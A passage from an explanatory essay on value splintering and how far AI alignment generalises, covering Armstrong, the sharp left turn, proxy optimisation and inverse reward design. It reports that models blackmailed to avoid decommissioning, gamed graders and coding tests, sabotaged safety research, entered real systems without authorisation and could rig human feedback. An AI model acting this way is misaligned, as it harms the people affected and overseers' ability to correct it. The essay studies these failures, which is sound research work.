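Some failures fall outside the claim, so it is not empty. If a programmer accidentally puts a minus sign in front of the reward, the agent behaves badly from the first day of training. An AI can also serve a criminal exactly as the criminal intends. Or an extortionist may threaten an AI with an outcome that everybody already agrees is terrible, and a better definition of "terrible" wouldn't help the AI respond without encouraging more threats. Still, nobody has counted how many alignment failures fall under the claim or outside it,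 and the count would depend on what one treats as a separate failure.

Often, the same fix doesn't work for all the cases in the group, and this is a more informative way to compare them. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels made a large difference, but no training task can penalise a model for correctly predicting its grader. Asking people more questions helps if they have a preference they haven't expressed, but it may not help if they have no preference.

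The causes differ as well. Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 training pipelines in which agents learned one or more tasks in sequence, and observed the agents in over 250 environments outside their training distribution. Salient features drove how the agents generalised, and goals learned early could persist and influence those learned later. Two agents that finish training on the same reward might therefore pursue different goals because they began with different tasks. A researcher would need the agents' training history to explain their behaviour, but could find the flaw in the police AI's written rule just by reading the rule.

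### Can anyone divide the problem?

Armstrong's case against dividing alignment into separate problems draws on his years of trying to solve it that way. He worked on AIs that only answer questions, AIs designed to have little impact, and AIs made indifferent to being switched off. He says these designs "kind of work", but only within narrow limits. An indifferent AI won't try to stop people from pressing the off switch, but it won't help them press it either, and it might melt the switch down to make a coin. People would prefer an AI that respects the switch's purpose, keeps any AIs it creates under control, and helps them decide when to use the switch. To do that, the AI has to extend interruptibility to new cases and weigh it against other things people care about.

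He gives a similar argument about human feedback. Suppose an AI needs only the uncoerced opinion of a well-informed person. A list of the future positions of atoms would be accurate but useless, so the AI has to summarise, and somebody has to decide whether to include the suffering of insects. "Uncoerced" is also hard to define. Pointing a gun at someone is plainly coercion, but if a child is about to die, people would want the AI to tell the parent to act at once and explain later, provided that the AI hadn't arranged the danger. Defining an informed, uncoerced opinion therefore involves several other values, although it looked like a narrow question about information.

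These examples show that useful safety methods need some ability to extend concepts, but not that each method needs all of it. Armstrong accepts that a method might in theory work with partial generalisation, but argues that the method and the partial skill would together amount to full generalisation, because solving alignment means solving value generalisation. That last premise is the point in dispute. If the aim is an AI that avoids disasters in the situations it will actually meet, a limited skill could be enough, even without a complete account of human values.

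One critic of Armstrong's view agrees that words like "dangerous" depend on human values, and that any realistic safe AI will contain some information about those values. But he thinks an AI could behave like a well-motivated personal assistant without learning all of them. Armstrong asked him about a hard case in which an AI's actions determine which of two new AI designs people deploy, and both designs will lead to situations unlike any people have faced before. The critic answered that the AI should describe the options truthfully and ask people which they prefer. If it can predict that their reply will depend on the order of its questions, it should ask how they want to be consulted, and if that fails too, it should choose at random or take an average. This procedure would work for many decisions, but the AI must still recognise which facts people need to hear, so it still has to generalise,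 though less than it otherwise would.

In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith divides the problem. He sets out four steps for controlling an AI's motivations, beginning with getting it to follow instructions on safe inputs, and he treats human-like philosophy and limits on an AI's options as separate topics. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Armstrong could reply that an AI still has to extend its good behaviour from safe inputs to dangerous ones, where it could successfully go rogue. Carlsmith's scheme does require this, but as one task among several and over a limited range of inputs. The two disagree mainly about how far an AI's good behaviour must generalise for it to be safe.

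Armstrong's own research plan also divides the problem into parts: recognising that an AI is in unfamiliar territory, choosing which features to use there, and reaching a good decision. He can consistently say that these are components of one skill, and that he objects to solving something like interruptibility on its own. But researchers could make progress on one component before the others, which is much of the reason for dividing a problem.

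The question has a practical side, because developers increasingly rely on several imperfect safety measures at once, a strategy called defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether alignment techniques fail independently or share their failures. Suppose a developer has three measures, each of which fails in 10% of dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in

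$$0.1^3=0.001$$

or 0.1% of those situations. Now suppose half of each measure's failures come from the same unfamiliar situations, which make up 5% of the total and defeat all three. Each measure still fails 10% of the time, but all three now fail together in just over 5% of situations, about fifty times as often.

Armstrong's view suggests that shared failures will be common. He argues that people typically design a safety method around an imagined scenario and rely on assumptions that hold in that scenario. If a new situation breaks the assumptions behind several methods at once, adding more methods of the same kind will help little. This version of the single-problem claim could be true even if alignment can be divided into separate problems, and researchers can test it by checking whether different safety methods fail on the same cases.

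Armstrong says his case rests on a "judgement call" that grouping these problems together makes sense. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change* he proposes to attempt the project and see whether it succeeds quickly or breaks into disconnected problems. A failed attempt would be hard to interpret, because a single problem can also be too difficult to solve. A sharper test would apply one method to several kinds of case, such as a displaced coin, a sensor the agent can falsify, and a goal written in the terms of outdated physics. If the method worked on the coin but needed a complete redesign for the sensor, developers would do better to treat the two separately.

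## From an invalid reward to harmful behaviour

An invalid reward function doesn't hurt anyone by itself. The police AI's rule about stopped hearts became invalid when surgeons began to transplant hearts, but it did no harm until the AI arrested a surgeon. The argument that value splintering leads to harm needs at least five premises:

1. Training leaves the goal open, because several candidates fit the data about equally well.
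2. In deployment, the agent reaches cases where the candidates require different actions.
3. The agent is still competent in those cases.
4. Optimisation favours those cases, so the agent reaches them more often than it would by chance.
5. Nobody corrects the agent in time.

Harm can occur without optimisation. The CoinRun agent, for example, missed coins only because somebody had moved them. But optimisation would make bad cases more common and more extreme.

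An argument that depends on five premises is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise has a 50% chance of holding for a given task, provided that the earlier ones hold, then all five hold for about 3% of tasks. That is a small risk for one task, but a company whose agents do thousands of tasks a day would see such failures daily.

### Knowing a value and acting on it

The police AI and the CoinRun agent knew almost nothing about what people want. A language model, by contrast, has learned from an enormous amount of human writing before it receives any reward. It can explain why a surgeon who transplants a heart has not killed the patient, and why a smiling statue is not happy. If the model already has the relevant concept, a little feedback might be enough to get the model to act on it, because training doesn't have to build the concept from examples.

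This objection refutes many older examples, in which a machine does something terrible because nobody told it what "happy" means. It also fits how current models usually behave. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), an essay first written for an audience at Anthropic, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned.

The usual reply is that a model can know a value without acting on it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studies a test in which a Claude model reads a company's emails and learns that a manager called Kyle is about to decommission it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. In one example, the model correctly recognised in its reasoning that this "could be considered blackmail", but went ahead because its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests.

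A language model knows what users want, but it may also know what a grader rewards, and it could act on either. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment on honesty, the late snapshot of o3 followed its grader rather than its developers. Knowing more about human values would not have changed which of the two it followed.

Kutasov and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether models behave better when they know more about the values they are meant to have. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The models that could recall more of it also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less. But reinforcement learning then improved the models' recall without improving their scores on the open-ended questions. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think,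 and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

The premise therefore holds in a weaker form for language models. Training still has to determine which of several well-developed concepts governs the model's behaviour, but it no longer has to pick out the intended goal from countless fragments such as colours and edges.

### Reaching the cases where candidates disagree

Designers can keep narrow systems, such as sorting robots, in familiar situations. This is harder for agents that use the internet or write and run their own programs.

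Mistakes can also put an agent in an environment its designers did not intend. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment had let them reach the internet. In a sealed environment, a model that attacks whatever it can reach behaves the same way as one that attacks only the systems in the exercise, but with internet access, only the first would attack outside systems.

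An agent's own discoveries can also create unfamiliar cases. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate about AI systems that move far beyond their training, describes how people produce new ideas, select the good ones and build on them. This gave humans options their ancestors never had, including ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception. An AI that does the same will keep producing situations its training did not cover, even if nothing else in the world changes.

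### The sharp left turn

Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. He expects some AI to eventually become good enough at subjects like physics, bioengineering and psychology to threaten the whole world, without being trained specifically for its most skilled feats. He calls this the "sharp left turn", and predicts that the AI's good behaviour will break down at the same time.

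His main analogy is with evolution. Our ancestors evolved hunger and sexual desire because these helped spread their genes. When humans became able to reason about genes, they did not start to eat and have sex in order to reproduce, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing. Their abilities carried over to a new environment, but they still wanted the things that had only correlated with spreading genes in the old one.

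Soares explains the difference by comparing good reasoning to a well that many kinds of training lead into. Accurate beliefs and sound plans are useful for almost any task, so an agent can learn them from many different tasks. But an agent can reason well in pursuit of almost any goal, and nothing comparable pulls the goal towards what people want. An agent with a wrong belief about a bridge can learn from its mistake when the bridge falls down, but if its goal is wrong and matched the right one throughout training, its predictions can all be correct, leaving it no similar mistake to learn from.

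He also thinks greater capability will undermine earlier safety training. Suppose a company trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games. A more capable AI may work out that being switched off would prevent it from achieving almost any goal. It would then have a reason to resist being switched off, which would compete with the trained habit.

Critics of the analogy point out important differences between evolution and AI training. Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they could pass on ideas much faster, and that language models already learn from human ideas in bulk. On this account, AI has no similar jump still to come. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* replies that passing on ideas is only part of progress, and that an AI that can also judge which ideas make sense and keep building on them could go far beyond what people know.

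That review described AI systems that use proof checkers to improve at mathematics, but none had yet proved a long-standing conjecture on its own. AI systems have since proved several. So competence can extend beyond the training examples, at least where a program can check the answers.

Another difference is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not make them care about it directly, whereas a language model already has concepts of honesty and harm when its safety training begins. Developers can also test for bad behaviour and change the training, which natural selection could not do. Soares accepts that this gives people a better chance than evolution had, but he doesn't think current proposals make good use of it.

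Beren Millidge argued the opposite in 2024, that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities. One reason is that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. For example, most people can tell that a bridge has collapsed without knowing how to design a sound one. A model might therefore recognise harm in situations where it is not yet skilled enough to cause any. But recognising harm doesn't make a model avoid it, as the blackmail example shows.

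The two sides also assume different levels of supervision. People can correct an AI's goals along the way if they keep judging its work as its abilities grow, but they have fewer chances to do so if it learns mostly on its own. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* uses this difference to partly reconcile the two sides, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

Soares's prediction is difficult to test in advance because he expects models to do better on measures of alignment until the turn comes. He therefore doesn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against the prediction. He says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could models passing some capability thresholds without a sharp turn, but he doesn't specify the thresholds. The argument from value splintering, however, depends on skill carrying over to a new case when the goal does not.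 That doesn't require a sudden turn, and it has already happened on a small scale in CoinRun.

### How far alignment training carries over

Experiments on language models can test part of the dispute. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three kinds of fictional dilemma, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then tried several kinds of extra training. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens (words or parts of words).

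| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with examples of good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good conduct and ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good conduct alone helped surprisingly little, although each showed the model behaving well in a situation much like the test. Adding the reasons for that conduct helped far more. Examples of advice to users worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas similar to the test, with about 1/28 as much text, even though the model itself never faced a dilemma in them.

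The quality of the reasons mattered too. In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

Training on similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the three tests but not on separate, broader audits, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

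Underspecification can explain this result, because the rules "behave well" and "refuse the temptation in scenes like this one" lead to the same action in every training dilemma. Examples without reasons fit both rules, while a full explanation fits the broader rule better.

In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The model seems to have learned some of its good conduct as the behaviour of a character called Claude.

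In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found wider improvements when they replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model did better than one trained on the usual data alone on 44 of 53 tests built independently by other researchers or teams, and significantly worse on three. Its scores were 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. When the new conversations covered only health, the model still improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating in code.

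The same study found that scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only about 0.1 across OpenAI's models. A good result on one test is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another, which is a reason not to rely on a few tests.

Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks used in training. They had first given it documents describing ways to cheat. As it learned to cheat, the model also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to, including sabotaging safety research. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations then made it behave well in chats, but not reliably when it worked as an agent.

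One of the researchers' remedies was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. The spread therefore depended on how training framed the cheating as well as on the reward for it. The experiment is good evidence that a faulty reward can damage behaviour beyond the task it applies to, although the researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, says stronger models are more vulnerable to this spread, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview with him.

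In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team is at the same company as Kutasov and colleagues, who wrote seven months earlier. The two accounts are compatible because only some training carries over widely. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their methods work.

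These results are evidence against the strong claim that alignment training never generalizes beyond its examples. But none of the studies measured how well both skills and values generalized to the same new situations, so they can't show whether values keep up as capabilities grow.

### What optimisation takes away

Optimising an incomplete goal can cause harm by taking resources from whatever the goal leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, the resulting loss has no limit.

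In their model, a state of the world $s$ has $L$ attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. A constraint $C(s)\le 0$ limits how much of these attributes the world can contain, so at the limit, more of one means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers only $J<L$ of the attributes, and the robot raises the proxy as far as it can.

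One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality, which is hard to measure. It leaves out diversity, which is also hard to measure, and well-being, which is extremely hard to measure.

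Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and no attribute can fall below 0.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Up to the second row, the proxy and the total rise together, so the proxy would look good in data from that period. After that, they move in opposite directions. The last step raises the proxy by only 1% but removes all the remaining diversity and well-being.

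Here the total never falls below 14.14, because no attribute can go below 0. For a loss without limit, take two attributes $x$ and $y$ with the constraint $x+y\le0$ and

$$U=-e^{-x}-e^{-y}$$

Both $x$ and $y$ start at 0, so the utility is −2. The proxy is $x$ alone, and the robot raises it by taking from $y$. Moving 1 unit from $y$ to $x$ lowers the utility to about −3.1, moving 5 lowers it to −148, and moving 10 lowers it to about −22,000.

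The theorem requires that, for any utility level $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact, which here means that it is bounded in every direction. One of these states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can still raise the proxy by taking a little from an attribute that the proxy omits. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with utility of at least $u$, so its utility must be below $u$. If the omitted attribute can fall far enough, a robot that keeps raising the proxy will therefore eventually push utility below any given level.

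This conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The proxy omits at least one attribute completely and never changes.
- The robot pushes the proxy all the way to its limit.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.
- Large trades between attributes eventually do more harm than good.

If the utility in the second example were $x+y$, the robot could move a million units from $y$ to $x$ without changing the utility. The set of good states would then be unbounded, and the theorem would not apply.

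Real systems may not meet these conditions. A reward learned from people's judgements can reflect many attributes indirectly, since people give lower ratings to results they dislike for any reason. Trained networks also don't necessarily optimise anything to its limit. The earlier bounds on proxy optimisation show that staying close to familiar behaviour can preserve much of a proxy's value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among several works that discuss limiting optimisation power for this reason.

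The theorem shows why a good record under weak optimisation is poor evidence of how a system will behave under strong optimisation, but it doesn't predict what today's systems will do. The traffic controllers behaved much like the recommender when they blocked the slip roads, sacrificing some drivers' journeys to raise the average speed.

### Correction in time

People can usually step in. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular correction can turn the same setup into a reliable improvement, if the robot wastes nothing and the person chooses the proxy well. The person should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most extra utility for each unit of the limited resource:

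$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

In the recommender example, this sensitivity equals $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but only about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy is the right one. When all four attributes reach 5, the sensitivities are equal, and the person should stop the system because the omitted attributes matter more beyond that point.

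The result also requires that the robot change the world slowly relative to how quickly people react, and that it not interfere when they adjust its goal. If the robot may waste resources, it can do arbitrary damage before anyone checks, so only switching it off at once guarantees no loss.

Developers already correct language models. Anthropic found the blackmail problem in its Claude 4 models and fixed it in later models, at least on that test. AI agents can now do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents devise training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and excessive flattery. The best methods reduced these problems significantly and worked on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

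However, people could already measure these failures. A correction can also remove a symptom and leave its cause. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases that resemble the test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere.

Removing the bad examples may not work either. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied models that learn from answers written by another model, the teacher. For some unwanted behaviours, including blackmail in a contrived scenario, they found small sets of prompts where replacing the answers with a different teacher's removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not. They still don't know which examples pass the behaviour on.

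Detection may also be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the easiest ways to notice that it is pursuing the wrong goal, so losing that ability would leave less time to respond. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect the network's internal activity instead.

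### Harmless, costly and catastrophic failures

The argument can hold for small harms but not for large ones. A failure is harmless if it does almost no damage and people can easily undo it, as when Gopher generated the question "What's 6?". It is serious if it causes real losses that people can repair or absorb. It is catastrophic if the damage is vast and irreversible, for example because people can no longer stop the AI that causes it.

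Experiments and ordinary use provide ample evidence of harmless failures, and the incidents of 2026 add evidence of harmful ones. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to get a better test score, and Claude models entered real systems without permission. In a separate test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access.

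Anthropic blames its models' incidents partly on poor operational security and partly on two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second problem fits the argument well, because the task left out the interests of the people who owned the systems. But the testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these incidents are weak evidence of how often the public versions would do the same.

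No system has caused a catastrophe in this way. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues wrote that models were not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to pose catastrophic risks. They added that their audits could not rule out situations in which Claude Opus 4.5 would choose to take catastrophic action. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* likewise combines a favourable view of most current models with serious worry about future ones.

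A catastrophe would require an agent competent enough to do vast damage and to prevent people from correcting it. The experiments on current models can't show how such an agent would behave. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem allows unlimited loss, but only on the assumption that optimisation continues to the end and nobody changes the goal. Anyone arguing that catastrophe is possible still has to establish, above all, that a real system could reach that position.

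## Detecting splintering and extending the goal

When a good human assistant meets an unfamiliar case, they notice that their instructions don't settle it, act cautiously, and ask. After a few answers, they can handle similar cases alone. The proposed remedies for splintering follow the same steps in the same order. An agent should notice when its candidate rewards disagree, act cautiously while they do, ask a person, and eventually extend the goal itself.

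### Noticing that candidates disagree

An alarm for unfamiliar inputs isn't enough, because almost every situation is new in some detail. The chat assistant has no reason to doubt its goal when it first meets a user who types only in capitals. It does have a reason when a smiling user clicks "disappointed", because two candidates that used to agree now give different scores. Armstrong's measure of splintering rises only in cases like the second, where the agent has to accept a lower score on one candidate to get a higher score on another.

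One reader of his 2020 account wrote that people tend to feel surprised or confused when their picture of the world changes, and torn when their goals splinter. The reader argued that we would want a personal assistant who felt either way to be careful and ask for help, so AI systems should do the same in both situations.

Another reader doubted that any alarm would detect every dangerous situation before it does harm. Machine learning researchers have many measures of uncertainty that prevent many kinds of failure, but none is certain to do this. Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree. The doubt is still serious because an agent can compare only the candidate goals it has. The CoinRun agent had learned to go right and had no second goal to check against, so it could not have noticed a disagreement.

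### Treating a written reward as evidence

Candidates can come from the reward function the designer wrote. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats this function as evidence about the intended goal instead of as the goal itself. The paper's example is Alice, an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to cross lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward that favours dirt over grass. She doesn't consider lava, which the robot later encounters.

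Alice tested her reward only on maps without lava. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the robot cannot infer from her choice whether she minds lava. The researchers compare this to conversation, where someone who hears "some of the apples are red" infers that not all of them are, because the speaker could easily have said "all". Similarly, the robot should interpret a reward by considering where the designer expected to use it.

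Formally, each reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in training:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ holds the weights that Alice wrote, $w^*$ the weights she intended, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. $\tilde\phi$ is the average amount of each feature that the robot meets when it follows the written reward in training. A larger $\beta$ means that the robot trusts Alice more as a designer. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to get a probability for each possible $w^*$. The training environment has no lava, so the lava weight drops out of the calculation, and the robot stays exactly as uncertain about it as it was before Alice wrote anything.

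### Planning for the worst case

The robot also needs a way to act on this uncertainty. Suppose it loses 1 point for each square of dirt it crosses, and it has three equally likely guesses for the score of a lava square. It can go straight across, over four squares of dirt and one of lava, or take a detour over eight squares of dirt.

| Score of a lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
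| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| −1 | −5 | −8 |
| 8 | 4 | −8 |
| *Average* | −5 | −8 |
| *Worst case* | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average goes through the lava. Averaging discards the uncertainty, because it gives the same plan as a single reward in which lava scores −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the path $\xi$ whose worst score under any sampled candidate is as high as possible:

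$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\,\min_{w}\; w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

The tests used small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. A robot that took the written reward literally often crossed the lava, while the cautious robot largely avoided it. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but at test time one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. The method therefore handled an omitted feature and a broken correlation in the same way.

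In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements for each square and had no feature for lava. It still mostly avoided lava when Alice's reward was a simple function of the measurements. Both robots did worse when she first trained a classifier to label the terrain and based the reward on those labels. The literal robot crossed more lava because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because Alice's reward was no longer a weighted sum of the measurements. It had to find a weighted sum that matched the behaviour she wanted and work out how uncertain to be about it.

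### Why caution can make an agent useless

Replacing the lava in the table with a pot of gold doesn't change the calculation. The robot has never seen gold either, so it has the same candidates and takes the same detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which builds on their method, describes risk-averse policies as seeking states where the candidates' rewards vary little. Such policies also avoid good surprises, because the candidates' rewards can vary just as much for a state that might be wonderful as for one that might be terrible.

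The worst case also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. Suppose an agent has two candidates and two possible actions:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 4 | 2 |
| Go | 5 | 1 |

If we measure relative to staying, going scores +1 under A and −1 under B, so its worst case is −1 and the agent stays. If we measure relative to going, staying has a worst case of −1 and the agent goes. The agent takes the reference action unless every candidate prefers the other. When the reference is the starting state, an uncertain agent tends to stay there. In the researchers' trials, the best reference was the average of the features in training, which makes the agent fall back on familiar behaviour. They expected the best reference to vary by situation.

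Considering more candidate reward functions makes the problem worse. For almost any new action, some reward function fits the training data but gives the action a very low score. An agent that considers every function that fits the data will do nothing new, but if it considers only a few, it may leave out the intended one. The method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues works well only if the true reward function, or something close to it, is among the candidates.

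Armstrong suggests that an agent adjust its caution to the degree of splintering. It would act normally while its candidates agree, conservatively when they disagree, and very conservatively when they disagree widely. This is better than constant caution because the agent can still do ordinary work. But caution alone doesn't let the agent distinguish lava from gold, which requires more information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be essential.

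### Asking a person

According to Armstrong, the agent should ask about cases that separate highly weighted candidates that are hard to satisfy together. In the factory that sorts rubes and bleggs, the machine would learn nothing by asking about another red cube, but from one answer about a red egg it would learn whether colour or shape matters.

This works as long as the agent wants to learn the answer. If it will later earn reward under whichever candidate the answer selects, it may prefer the answer that selects a candidate that is easier to satisfy. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues) gives the example of a child who can ask only one parent for career advice. If the parent answers "banker", the child adopts a reward function for banking, which will yield 10, and if the parent answers "doctor", the child adopts one for medicine, which will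 yield 1.

Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child asks the mother because her answer leads to a reward of 10, and so chooses the answer while appearing to ask for advice. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change the reward function it should expect to learn.

An agent may even give up reward to rig the answer. Suppose that asking the mother involves a long journey, which takes 1 point off either career. The child still asks her, because banking now yields 9 and the father's answer would lead to only 1. Yet the journey lowers the score by both standards, from 10 to 9 for banking and from 1 to 0 for medicine. The paper proves that riggable processes can lead an agent to choose actions that are certain to lose reward in this way under every reward function it might learn.

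Preventing the agent from shifting the expected answer is not enough either. Suppose, for example, that a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to learn to want that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it will want the other side to win. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is not riggable. But the agent still reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

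The researchers therefore want a stronger property. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions don't affect. If the child knows that both parents agree but not what they think, asking either one only reveals a fact. The paper also gives a counterfactual method for making any learning process uninfluenceable, in which the agent tries to learn what the answer would have been if it had followed some fixed policy. This requires a good model of how people would have reacted to events that never happened.

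This works well for unexpressed preferences, which people already have, but badly for undefined ones. If nobody has decided whether a brain that repeats one happy moment is happy, there may be no fact for the agent to discover, and the wording of the question can determine the answer. A counterfactual would give a definite result, but one that depends on an arbitrary choice of policy.

In 2021, Armstrong proposed giving the agent examples of manipulative and honest questions and having it prefer questions that resemble the honest ones. He expected this to stop working eventually. A sufficiently capable agent could get either answer using only questions that count as honest according to its examples, and it could also predict how people would label further examples. More labels would then give it no new information, and it would have to rely on its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution.

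In 2026 he also argued that an agent can share people's present values and still mislead them. According to *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, some future situations will involve influence that our current standards don't classify as pressure or trickery, and an agent that faithfully applies those standards would not object to using it. In *scalable oversight*, AI systems help people judge the work of stronger systems, for example by debating each other. This is meant to keep human judgement useful for longer. Armstrong says he found several flaws in early versions. Supporters of the idea fixed them easily, but he thinks that a heavily patched system in which nobody can currently find a flaw is still far from safe.

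These arguments apply to agents that can predict people's answers and benefit from getting a particular answer. A sorting machine that asks about a red egg does neither. In most current uses, the main difficulty is recognising when to ask.

### Preserving background features

Some features never varied in training, so neither the agent nor its designers ask about them. In Armstrong's example, an AI learns to tell happy people from sad ones, then replaces the people with humanoid robots that look happy. The training examples were all human, happy or sad, so the reward doesn't depend on being human.

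In 2020 he proposed adding a preference for situations that resemble the training ones. Let $Q(e)$ be the probability of situation $e$ under the training model, so that $\log Q(e)$ is a large negative number when the situation is unusual. His formula for the new reward is

$$R_{\text{preserve}}=(\max R-R)\cdot\log Q$$

where $\max R$ is the highest reward found in training. This formula doesn't do what he intended. When $R$ is at its maximum, the bracket is zero, so the whole expression is zero however strange the situation is. Since $\log Q$ is never positive, zero is also the highest score available. The table compares the formula with a plain sum, $R+\alpha\log Q$, using natural logarithms and $\alpha=0.1$.

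| Situation | $R$ | $Q$ | Armstrong's formula | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy person | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Unhappy person | 0 | 0.1 | −2.3 | −0.23 |
| Robot that looks happy | 1 | 0.000001 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Robot that looks unhappy | 0 | 0.000001 | −13.8 | −1.38 |

Under Armstrong's formula, the robot that looks happy gets the same top score as the happy person. The formula penalises strangeness only where the reward is already low, but an agent optimising its reward will look for places where it is high. Armstrong also mentions adding a multiple of this expression to $R$, but that has the same flaw because the added term is still zero at the maximum.

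The plain sum correctly ranks the robot below even the unhappy person, but only if $\alpha$ is high enough. With these numbers, an agent that can't cheer someone up will prefer the robot if $\alpha$ is below about 0.087. But as with the gold, if $\alpha$ is high enough to prevent that, the agent will also reject improvements that are equally unusual. A world in which a cure has just ended a common disease might also have a probability of one in a million, in which case it gets the same penalty as the robot.

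Armstrong recognised that preserving every background feature would be far too restrictive. Time is a feature, for example, and every moment after training differs from the moments during it. An AI trained on one group of people would also penalise anyone who lacked a feature that everyone in the group shared. He suggested grouping similar situations together and limiting the size of the penalty, so that a tiny probability doesn't outweigh everything else.

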